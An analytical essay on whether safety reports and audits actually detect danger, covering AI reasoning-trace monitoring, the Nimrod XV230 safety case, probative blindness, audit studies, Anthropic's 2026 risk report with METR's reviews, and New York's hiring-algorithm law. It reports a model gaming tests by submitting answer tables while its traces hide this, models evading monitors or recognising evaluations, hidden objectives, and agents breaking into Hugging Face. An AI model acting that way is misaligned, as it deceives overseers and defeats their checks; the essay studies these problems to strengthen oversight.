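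Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) demonstrated this with small models in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model faulty programs to repair and rewarded it for passing tests it could see. It soon passed nearly all of these but only about 32% of a hidden set, because it often submitted a table of the expected answers instead of a repair. Its traces almost never mentioned the table, although nobody had penalised the traces.

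Jia and colleagues then left the reward alone and changed which text the model learned from. In the steadiest version, only the trace contributed directly to the adjustments. The model still submitted tables of answers, but its traces disclosed them much more often. A larger model trained this way on mathematics was misled by wrong hints as easily as one trained normally, but it kept mentioning the hints, while the normally trained model mentioned them less and less. As in Google's run, shortcuts did not become rarer, but here they became easier to see instead of harder. That is better for a checker who wants to know what a model does, even though the traces look worse.

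### A curtain in a phone factory

People who are being watched can also improve how their work looks instead of the work itself. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied this at a mobile phone factory in southern China. Managers could see across the whole floor, and every production line displayed its hourly output on a whiteboard. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary workers for a month, and only three senior people knew who they were.

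The other workers taught the students a fast way to do their jobs and an official way for when a manager came past. In one task, the official method was to stick bar codes onto chip covers one at a time and scan them afterwards. The workers instead scanned the stickers on the roll and then applied them quickly by hand, which one student estimated was at least four times as fast. One worker regularly wrote on a whiteboard, without checking the computer's count, that the line had made 240 units in the past hour, because any other number brought managers over to complain.

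These workers earned a flat rate and their tricks helped the line reach its targets, so they weren't hiding laziness. But explaining a better method to managers was difficult and risky, because managers wanted data the workers didn't have and tended to blame any problem on a departure from the posted instructions.

Ten months later, Bernstein returned to run an experiment. Its main idea came from a worker who said her line would be far more productive with curtains all round it. The factory had 16 lines making nearly identical wireless data cards. Each line had a day and a night shift, making 32 line-shifts. Bernstein randomly chose two lines (four line-shifts) and put them behind curtains for five months.

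| Average output per hour, without defects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216 | 240 |
| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or roughly 11%. Estimates that allow for lasting differences between individual lines put the gain at 15 to 17 units. Bernstein also had to rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder because they know someone is studying them. Output rose more on the night shift (from 212 to 247) than on the day shift (from 220 to 233), even though the night shift believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing.

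The size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines in a single factory were behind curtains. Workers attributed the gain roughly equally to making quick fixes, trying out new ideas, and having fewer interruptions and less to hide.

The managers could still see some of what happened on the curtained lines, because computers counted units and defects there. Workers kept writing smooth hourly figures on the whiteboard outside the curtain, but inside it they put the computer's real count on a screen to see how they were doing. Filling in the whiteboard had become a ritual, while the automatic count, which resembles an AI agent's action log, still depended on what the line produced.

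The comparison with AI has limits. The factory workers knew who was watching and chose what to hide, while a model in training may have no information about its grader. The workers also hid useful practices, whereas the shortcuts in Google's run defeated the purpose of the task, so Bernstein's results don't justify leaving AI agents unwatched. In both cases, though, observers penalised visible departures from the approved method and got a better imitation of it. AI developers are trying to keep watching without punishing what they see, which Bernstein's experiment didn't test because it removed the observers.

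### When an ugly trace costs the developer something

A developer that doesn't penalise its model's reasoning in training can still be penalised by others for what that reasoning contains. Suppose a court treated every trace in which a model considered cheating as a sign of negligence by its developer. A company with thousands of such traces on file would look worse than a company with none, even if the second company had trained its model not to write such thoughts down or had never kept the traces. Developers would then have reason to record too little, unlike banks, which report too much because they face fines for what they leave out.

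A developer could train the model to write cleaner reasoning traces, show outsiders only summaries, or withhold the traces. Training does the most damage, because afterwards even the developer can't read the original reasoning. If the developer summarises or withholds traces but keeps the originals, an investigator with the right to see them can still learn something.

Developers already withhold much of their models' written reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that in May 2026, OpenAI still gave its customers only summaries. Anthropic could return a trace in full, as a summary or not at all, and by default it returned none for its Fable and Mythos models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* explains that rivals can use published traces to train their own models, and that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Because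 developers have these other reasons to withhold traces, the practice isn't evidence that they fear punishment. Punishment would plausibly make them more secretive, but that is still a prediction.

The same paper makes a strong case for more disclosure. Without it, traces could slowly become less informative, and outsiders might notice only after monitoring had failed. Publishing measurements would embarrass a developer that let this happen and reassure each company that its rivals were also accepting the drawbacks of keeping traces readable. But outsiders can't reproduce those measurements without the traces, so the paper proposes giving raw traces to qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, while publishing only a few indicators. The non-profit evaluator METR has already received raw traces from several developers, under agreed terms, for a pilot risk assessment.

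After OpenAI disclosed the drop in monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces, a US senator pressed the company's chief executive about it. OpenAI still released the model in September 2026, which suggests that embarrassment alone is a weak restraint. Other developers may have noticed that OpenAI drew this criticism because it measured the problem and published the result. Requiring every developer to report the same indicators would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

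On balance, the risk of cleaned-up traces bears more on how to require disclosure than on whether to require it. A regulator could punish harmful conduct, and punish developers for destroying or altering traces, without punishing them for what honest traces contain. Somebody still has to act on what the traces reveal, or reading them becomes a ritual too. Developers can do this without training the model on the text that exposed the problem, for example by blocking a dangerous action or fixing a test that is too easy to cheat. Some pressure towards clean traces would remain, because a company that scraps every model with ugly traces is selecting for clean ones. But the effect should be much weaker, because the company would be choosing among a few models instead of a vast number of training attempts.

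By late 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had both reported that newer models needed written reasoning less and could do more without it. A developer that sees reasoning traces as a liability therefore loses less capability by building models that write fewer of them. A law that only requires developers to disclose existing traces wouldn't prevent this.

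## Safety cases and audits that reassured without finding the danger

A regulator who can't follow every decision inside a complicated system can instead ask for a written argument that the whole system is safe. Companies that build aircraft, run railways and drill for oil have produced safety cases and similar assessments for decades, and auditors have checked them. After some of these systems caught fire or exploded, investigators could compare the documents with the faults that had been there all along.

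### The loss of a Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew got warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor eleven minutes after refuelling. Within a minute, the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday, but the aircraft exploded and all 14 people on board died.

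The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why the people responsible for the aircraft had considered it safe. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, he concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe, and that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 had contributed. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the pipe ran at about 400 degrees. The fire broke out where the crew couldn't reach it and there was no automatic extinguisher. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had got used to it.

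The aircraft's safety case was only eighteen months old. The Ministry of Defence had hired the manufacturer, BAE Systems, to write it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost several hundred thousand pounds.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints part of the review's summary, in which Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as a form-filling exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". None of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The Ministry of Defence's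 team signed it off during a PowerPoint session. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) admits failings and apologises.

Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had similar faults. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them at great length, partly to justify the invoice and partly for what he called the "thud factor". The documents gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They often described an old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear, and then sat on a shelf.

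### The step that would have found the fire

Nobody needed a cleverer method to find this hazard, because it was already on the list. At a meeting in August 2004, the ministry's team and BAE Systems considered an explosion in the dry bay, the compartment where the fuel later met the pipe, and graded it "improbable". Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that they should have graded it higher and that it had warranted further action. (A news report of his evidence survives in a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.)

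To grade that hazard properly, the team had to know how often fuel escaped, whether anything in the bay could ignite it, and whether the crew could put out a fire there. The team could have consulted the RAF's history of leaks, and maintainers worked on aircraft with the hot pipe and without the extinguisher. An afternoon with the engineers at Kinloss might well have been enough to answer these questions. The grading meeting was the step that should have exposed the danger, but it failed because the grade didn't depend on the condition of the aircraft.

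The sign-off was another chance to catch the problem, but the decision didn't depend on what the record showed. Anyone who had asked how many hazards were still open would have learned that the safety case was unfinished, even without knowing which hazard would prove fatal.

Baber also said that his team would not have passed the aircraft as safe if they had known then what they knew by the inquest. This is partly fair, because one hazard stands out in hindsight, while the people at the meeting had a long list of them to consider. But it doesn't excuse leaving 40% of the list open.

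The safety case missed the fire risk, but who was to blame is disputed. *The Nimrod Review*'s chapter on the ministry describes a drive to cut costs by 20% in five years, and a 1998 airworthiness team that had warned of low manning and declining experience. A critic's website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, argues that the failures went back to the mid-1980s and that Haddon-Cave publicly blamed the wrong officers. If the critic is right, the ministry's system was broken for longer than the review reported.

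### Probative blindness

The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander have a name for work of this kind. In Rae and Alexander (2017), *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, an activity is probatively blind when it gives people confidence in safety that is "disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". ("Probative" is a lawyer's word for evidence that helps to prove something.) They look for three things:

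- somebody carried out a specific safety activity at a particular time;
- people intended or believed that it would provide new information about safety;
- the organisation's beliefs about safety did not change as a result.

The term applies to one use of a technique by particular people on a particular occasion, since the same method can be informative one time and uninformative another.

The last item on their list is too broad if read literally. A thorough inspection of a sound aircraft also leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged, and there is nothing wrong with that inspection. The test should be whether beliefs would have changed if the aircraft had been dangerous. Rae and Alexander seem to mean this, since they also write of an activity's inability to cause any change in belief. On that reading, a blind activity has a likelihood ratio near 1, but people treat it as if the ratio were much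 higher.

The examples come from four accidents and show that people can miss danger in quite different ways. In January 2013, batteries failed on two new Boeing 787s, and one caught fire. The manufacturer had put every battery through a CT scanner to look for stray debris and wrinkles inside the cells. After the accidents, investigators found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show either, so even a careful reader could not have used a clean scan to rule them out.

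In 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explained away an accurate pressure reading. To test whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas, they lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched to see if it rose again, which would mean a leak. It rose because the cement had failed, but the crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", a previously unknown phenomenon in which fluid around the pipe supposedly squeezed it. They repeated the test through a different pipe, saw low pressure there, and counted the test as passed. The well blew out, and 11 people died.

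Safety work can even cause an organisation to lose knowledge it already has. When the Australian government subsidised home insulation in 2009, people from the industry told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, and the resulting risk register omitted workplace safety. Four young installers died, two by electrocution while stapling foil. Rae and Alexander call the workshops a case of "retrograde probative amnesia".

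The Nimrod wasn't one of the four, but Rae and Alexander discuss it when they turn to causes. Its safety case was meant from the start to document "the high level of corporate confidence in the safety of the Nimrod aircraft". The RAF was already using the aircraft in a war, so a bad result would have been expensive and embarrassing. Both circumstances are among the seven conditions that Rae and Alexander think lead to blindness, along with a strong prior belief in safety and a separation between the analysts and the people who operate the system. On this account, the Nimrod safety case was closer to the drilling test than to the CT scans, because the procedure could have revealed the danger but the people using it were not prepared to let it.

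Rae and Alexander's cases can't show how common this is, because they chose accidents in which beliefs about safety had mattered. They present the seven conditions as cautious hypotheses. They cite an earlier estimate that about 20% of accidents involve a hazard that the safety analysis missed but could reasonably have caught. That estimate excludes cases like the Nimrod, where someone listed the hazard and then dismissed it. Rae and Alexander want researchers to study ordinary projects where nothing has gone wrong, which is the right next step.

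### What auditors ask people to fix

Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to check the process and not the substance. Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector told him that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

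*Audit masquerade*, a study by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, looked for this pattern in routine audits rather than in accidents. It collected 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors had told organisations to make. If audits find serious dangers, many of these actions should change equipment or the way people do hazardous work. The Safety of Work, a podcast that interviewed Hutchinson about the study, reports that the audits were only weakly connected to physical safety improvements. Hutchinson said that some audits were "very poorly calibrated" for exploring day-to-day work and operational risk. He also warned that audits can fail silently, because an auditor who overlooks a danger writes the same reassuring report as one who had no danger to find.

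This is better evidence than a collection of disasters, because nobody picked the audits for having ended badly. But a change to a document isn't always trivial, since a clearer work permit may stop someone from opening a pressurised pipe. A list of corrective actions also can't show what the auditors overlooked. Somebody would have to inspect the same sites independently and compare the findings. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits improve the safety of work.

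Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) reviewed 44 reports on major accidents and sorted the investigators' complaints about audits into nine kinds of failure. The investigators already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what a better audit could have found, so their complaints are more useful as a list of things to check than as proof. Blewett and O'Keeffe's *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011) concluded that the auditing of workplace safety systems in South Australia had become a ritual.

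Some audits find the problem and still change nothing. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* gives the example of a New Jersey Transit train that crashed in September 2016, killing one person and injuring 114. Federal auditors had already called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on board, and the train had neither. Rae and Alexander would not call this blindness, because the auditors saw the fault and reported it. The failure came after the audit, when its findings did not lead to the changes the auditors had called for.

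### Plans for disasters nobody could manage

A safety case concerns a machine that people can inspect, but organisations also have to write plans for events they have never faced. The American sociologist Lee Clarke called many of these plans "fantasy documents" in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. His examples included plans for cleaning up an enormous oil spill at sea, evacuating Long Island after a nuclear accident, and carrying on after a nuclear war. The planners had little relevant experience, so they borrowed from smaller and more manageable events, assuming, for example, that the response to a small spill could be scaled up for a huge one. Clarke argued that such plans are mainly symbolic. They reassure the public and regulators that experts have the danger under control, which allows the oil terminal or power station to go ahead.

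Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, describe a more everyday version, in which a contract may forbid work from starting until there is a safety plan, so somebody writes one and work starts. They call a document used this way an "enabling device" and explain how it can become disconnected from the actual risk.

A plan for a disaster that hasn't happened can still be based on evidence. An oil company, for example, can take its boats out in bad weather and measure how much floating material they recover. Without such exercises, nobody can find out that the plan is wrong until people need it.

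### Whether arguing for safety is the mistake

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the idea of a safety case, not just in careless ones. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety, usually find some, and pay less attention to evidence of danger, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson proposes that safety engineers instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

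Decent evidence supports her diagnosis. Rae and Alexander cite experiments in which people examined information less critically when it favoured the conclusion they preferred, though nobody had run such an experiment on safety information. NASA's behaviour before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 fits the pattern closely. A piece of foam had struck the wing during launch. A computer model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers discounted this because they believed the model overestimated damage. Managers wanted proof that the shuttle was unsafe before they would act, when they should have wanted proof that it was safe.

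But Columbia is also evidence against blaming safety cases specifically. NASA relied on flight reviews, and Boeing had to satisfy special conditions and numerical targets set by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Neither was writing a safety case in the British sense, yet both showed the same bias, so abolishing the format wouldn't remove it.

Despite his scorn, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them "invaluable" when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", writing them in-house, and giving front-line crews and maintainers a major role. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, and listing where more work is needed. Defenders of safety cases generally offer some mix of three protections: independent review, regular updating, and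 a duty to include counterarguments.

Independent review has the most evidence, and much of it is discouraging. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the danger. On the 787, the battery maker assumed that a short circuit in one cell wouldn't spread to the others, based on one documented test in which someone drove a nail through a cell. Thales, the electrical contractor, built its risk analysis on that assumption, Boeing built on Thales's analysis, and FAA engineers reviewed the result. Several independent reviews failed to expose how little evidence supported the assumption. This shows that extra reviewers add little if each one starts from the last one's conclusion. It doesn't show that review is useless, because accident reports leave out the reviews that prevented accidents.

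A safety document needs updating when the system changes, because the old version won't cover new faults. The Australian insulation scheme switched from a few large contractors to many small firms, but nobody revised the risk register. NASA did review its foam problem repeatedly over twenty years, but each time it treated the earlier acceptance as a reason to accept the problem again. By Columbia's final flight, an engineer who called foam a danger would have been contradicting a review that many colleagues had taken part in one mission earlier.

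The duty to include counter-arguments has the best reasoning behind it, because it directly targets the bias that the experiments found. Kelly lists a lack of people with the skill to challenge a safety case among the classic traps. But there is no good test of whether the duty works, and writers could easily meet it with a page of harmless objections. According to Rae and Alexander, even the techniques of safety analysis have very little evidence behind them, and the existing evidence suggests that results vary a lot depending on who does the analysis. Economists have run randomised trials on factory auditors, but nobody seems to have done the same for safety cases.

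So Leveson's account of the problem is better supported than any proposed solution, including hers. Until someone tests the solutions, it is worth asking any organisation with many safety documents Rae and Alexander's more modest question: how often has this work led it to change a design or stop an operation?

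## AI companies' safety reports and what outside checks have found

AI developers have published safety documents for only a few years, but outsiders have already checked some of them, and a few development and release plans have changed after an evaluation. The most useful case is Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, because the evaluator METR read the unpublished version and then commented publicly. The report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July 2026, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

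### What Anthropic argued

The longest part of the report covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic asks whether such a model could use its access to an organisation's systems to do lasting damage. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, such as sabotaging safety research, planting a back door in code for a later model to use, or copying itself to outside computers.

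Anthropic rates this risk as low for two main reasons. It thinks severe misalignment is unlikely, because tests and everyday use would probably have revealed it. It also expects to catch most attempts at harm by models working inside the company. It expects that a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many attempts would happen in monitored settings, a monitor would flag at least one, and staff would then step in.

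Both reasons depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to get round oversight without leaving signs). If that claim is wrong, a lack of bad signs is much weaker evidence.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains disclosures that a company writing only for show would have left out, and they suggest that its conclusions weren't fixed in advance. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) had put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". According to ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has now raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and accepted that its earlier rating for known chemical and biological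 weapons had been too favourable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further failures from the report, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Why METR agreed and still found the report inadequate

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions.

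METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

These judgments are compatible, because a model that can't carry out a long sabotage plan is fairly safe whatever its aims are. But this reason for calling the risk low weakens as models become more capable, and capabilities are getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information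 from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's own best task-based tests had stopped being hard enough to tell its models apart.

Some of the evidence that influenced METR was missing from the public version. Anthropic had withheld certain examples, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters a great deal to the argument about repeated attempts. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability p and a model makes n separate attempts, then

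chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, a monitor that catches 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. If it catches only 5%, the chance falls to 40%. The true chance could be lower still, because a monitor that misses one attempt for a particular reason will probably miss similar ones. A member of the public could therefore read the argument carefully, find no error, and still come away too confident.

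In Anthropic's defence, it never claimed to have ruled out misalignment. It worded its claims as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely". Its listed limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. In March, METR (2026) had made evaluation awareness its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. So the two sides largely agree about what could go wrong, but disagree about how reassuring it is that Anthropic hasn't seen it happen.

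An earlier review is a clearer example of a verdict that didn't depend on the record. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument from February that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and, in METR's view, poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

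METR deserves credit for explaining this, since a bare "we agree" would have made the report look much better supported than it was. The review also had an effect, because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text as they had discussed, but it couldn't have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, which customers had already been using for months.

### How much outsiders were allowed to see and publish

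METR's access to Anthropic and the company's control over what METR could publish both varied widely over the autumn of 2026. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR staff working at the company for more than eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment for that work, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

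| Outside check | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 system card, September | Company's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and METR's own tests over 10 working days | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
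| Study of research speed, November | About fifteen interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

More access for evaluators did not mean that the public saw more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and arguably also about safety, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

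In the same month, METR showed that the wording of Anthropic's public August report did not convey how close the company might be to an early warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at a doubling of its rate of progress, compared with the rate before AI assistance. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the report. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

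Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But it concealed how close the company thought it was to its own threshold, which it had revised since its previous report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

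The terms have since improved. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff get nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. But a right to redact evidence can still keep readers from checking that analysis.

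### The audit gap

Even an evaluator who sees every document may be unable to check the most important claims. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a May 2026 position paper by Seth and Sankarapu, ranks access to an AI system on five levels. At the lowest level, an evaluator sees only the model's behaviour. The second level adds documentation, the third and fourth give partial and full access to the model's internals, and the fifth is access from inside the state. The paper's "audit gap" is the difference between the level of access that a legal instrument's evidence implicitly assumes and the level that independent evaluators can routinely get.

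An evaluator might test the claim that a model has no hidden objective by giving the model thousands of tasks, some of which tempt it to misbehave. If it behaves well in all of them, it may have no hidden objective, or it may have one but have recognised the tests and waited to pursue it.

The value of a clean test record depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the model has a hidden objective. If such a model would pass all the tests one time in ten, a clean record lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it would pass eight times in ten, the chance only falls to about 4%. The evaluator doesn't know which pass rate is closer to the truth. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that recognised the first set as tests would probably recognise the next.

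With access to the model's internals, the evaluator could train a probe to look for signs of deception. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In the example, a clean result from a probe that accurate would lower the 4% to about 0.2%. But the probes in those experiments were trained on known examples of deception, and may do much worse at detecting an objective that nobody has thought of. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods can't close the gap on their own yet. They want developers to include these methods in the voluntary access that evaluators already get before a release.

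Seth and Sankarapu's argument about hidden objectives is strong, but their account of the law is weaker. They give California's SB 53 their worst rating, which means it presumes a kind of access that independent evaluators don't have. Yet the law doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objective. They also say that SB 53 dropped an earlier bill's civil penalties, but SB 53 does include civil penalties. Their ratings leave out one-off arrangements, so METR's weeks at Anthropic wouldn't count. They consider behavioural tests good enough for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain capability or that its bias stays within set limits.

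OpenAI recognises some of the same limits. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses whether the company's tests carry over to real use and whether models notice they are being tested. OpenAI combines these tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. For example, companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

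### Anthropic's promise to pause

A safety framework can also contain promises, which are easier to check than claims about what goes on inside a model. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks of going ahead were acceptable. In February 2026, the third version dropped those commitments where they bound Anthropic alone. It relies on a published roadmap and on risk reports like the one from August.

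Anthropic argued that if it stopped while its rivals carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change again in an October reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and summarises Amodei's defence of the change as a need for flexibility. Amodei argues more broadly that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company stays at the frontier.

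Critics objected that people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. Calvin listed the change among his reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. He also listed a second document, a "frontier compliance framework", which he said was weaker than the main policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If regulators can enforce only that second document, a developer could break the promises in its main policy without a legal penalty.

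A promise to pause is binding only if it holds when a company has strong reasons not to pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition grew, before it had publicly stopped any work under it, so nobody saw it tested. The old text was probably more than ceremonial, because Anthropic accepted public criticism in order to rewrite it. Organisations can leave a purely ceremonial policy in place for decades because it never gets in their way. The most likely explanation is that people at the company thought the old wording might one day force a decision they would regret.

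The change made safety findings less binding. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop work after a finding that it couldn't show its models were safe enough. Now it has to explain its reasoning, and its leaders decide what to do. They may still decide to slow down, but outsiders can no longer predict this from the document.

### Evaluations that changed a decision

Developers have sometimes slowed down or restricted a model after a bad result. In one of the most direct public examples, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Internal evaluations had found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding by agents, and OpenAI classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own framework.

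The pause didn't last long. Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *AI #181*, that Astra was still on track for a wide release, and it came out in September. A short pause can be worthwhile if engineers use it to add safeguards. But it's difficult to say how much the evaluation contributed, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier, and an actual break-in may have persuaded managers more than a test score could. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow development further while it overhauled its research and training systems, which X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) linked to the break-in. The same issue reported that OpenAI had delayed a model release, citing a safety review. Cotra reports that Anthropic also slowed some of its training after the summer's incidents.

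In his reply to Calvin, Amodei counts the delay of Mythos among the steps that cost Anthropic money and made its models safer. He also says the company put strong biological safeguards on its models partly because of concerning results in uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with dangerous work. A restriction that customers notice and complain about is better evidence than a delay, because it keeps costing the company money. But Amodei was defending Anthropic's record, so he naturally chose examples that favour it.

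Model 2 shows how hard it is to interpret an unreleased model. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, but Anthropic hadn't released it by the date the August report covers. Mowshowitz found the reason unclear. Anthropic may have considered it too risky, too expensive to run, or not worth selling with a better model on the way. If risk was the reason, Anthropic's reports on the models it does release are more reassuring.

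These cases show that safety evaluations sometimes affect what developers do, but not how often. Companies have good reason to announce a pause that makes them look responsible, and less reason to announce that managers overruled a worrying result. Some decisions in favour of safety also stay private, such as when engineers fix a problem early or managers cancel a project that nobody outside had heard of. A count of public pauses could therefore overstate or understate how much evaluations matter.

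### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Most of these checks took place because a developer agreed to them. New York City requires checks on a different kind of AI, software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law has been in force long enough for researchers to see its effects.

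The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by sex, race and ethnicity:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.70. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool has a low one to publish the figure and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone sue under other anti-discrimination laws.

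For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents as a job seeker might. Across 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The rest did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, and they don't have to publish that decision. When the investigators found no report, the employer might have been ignoring the law, using no such software, or using it in a way that its lawyers considered exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell the lawful cases from the unlawful ones.

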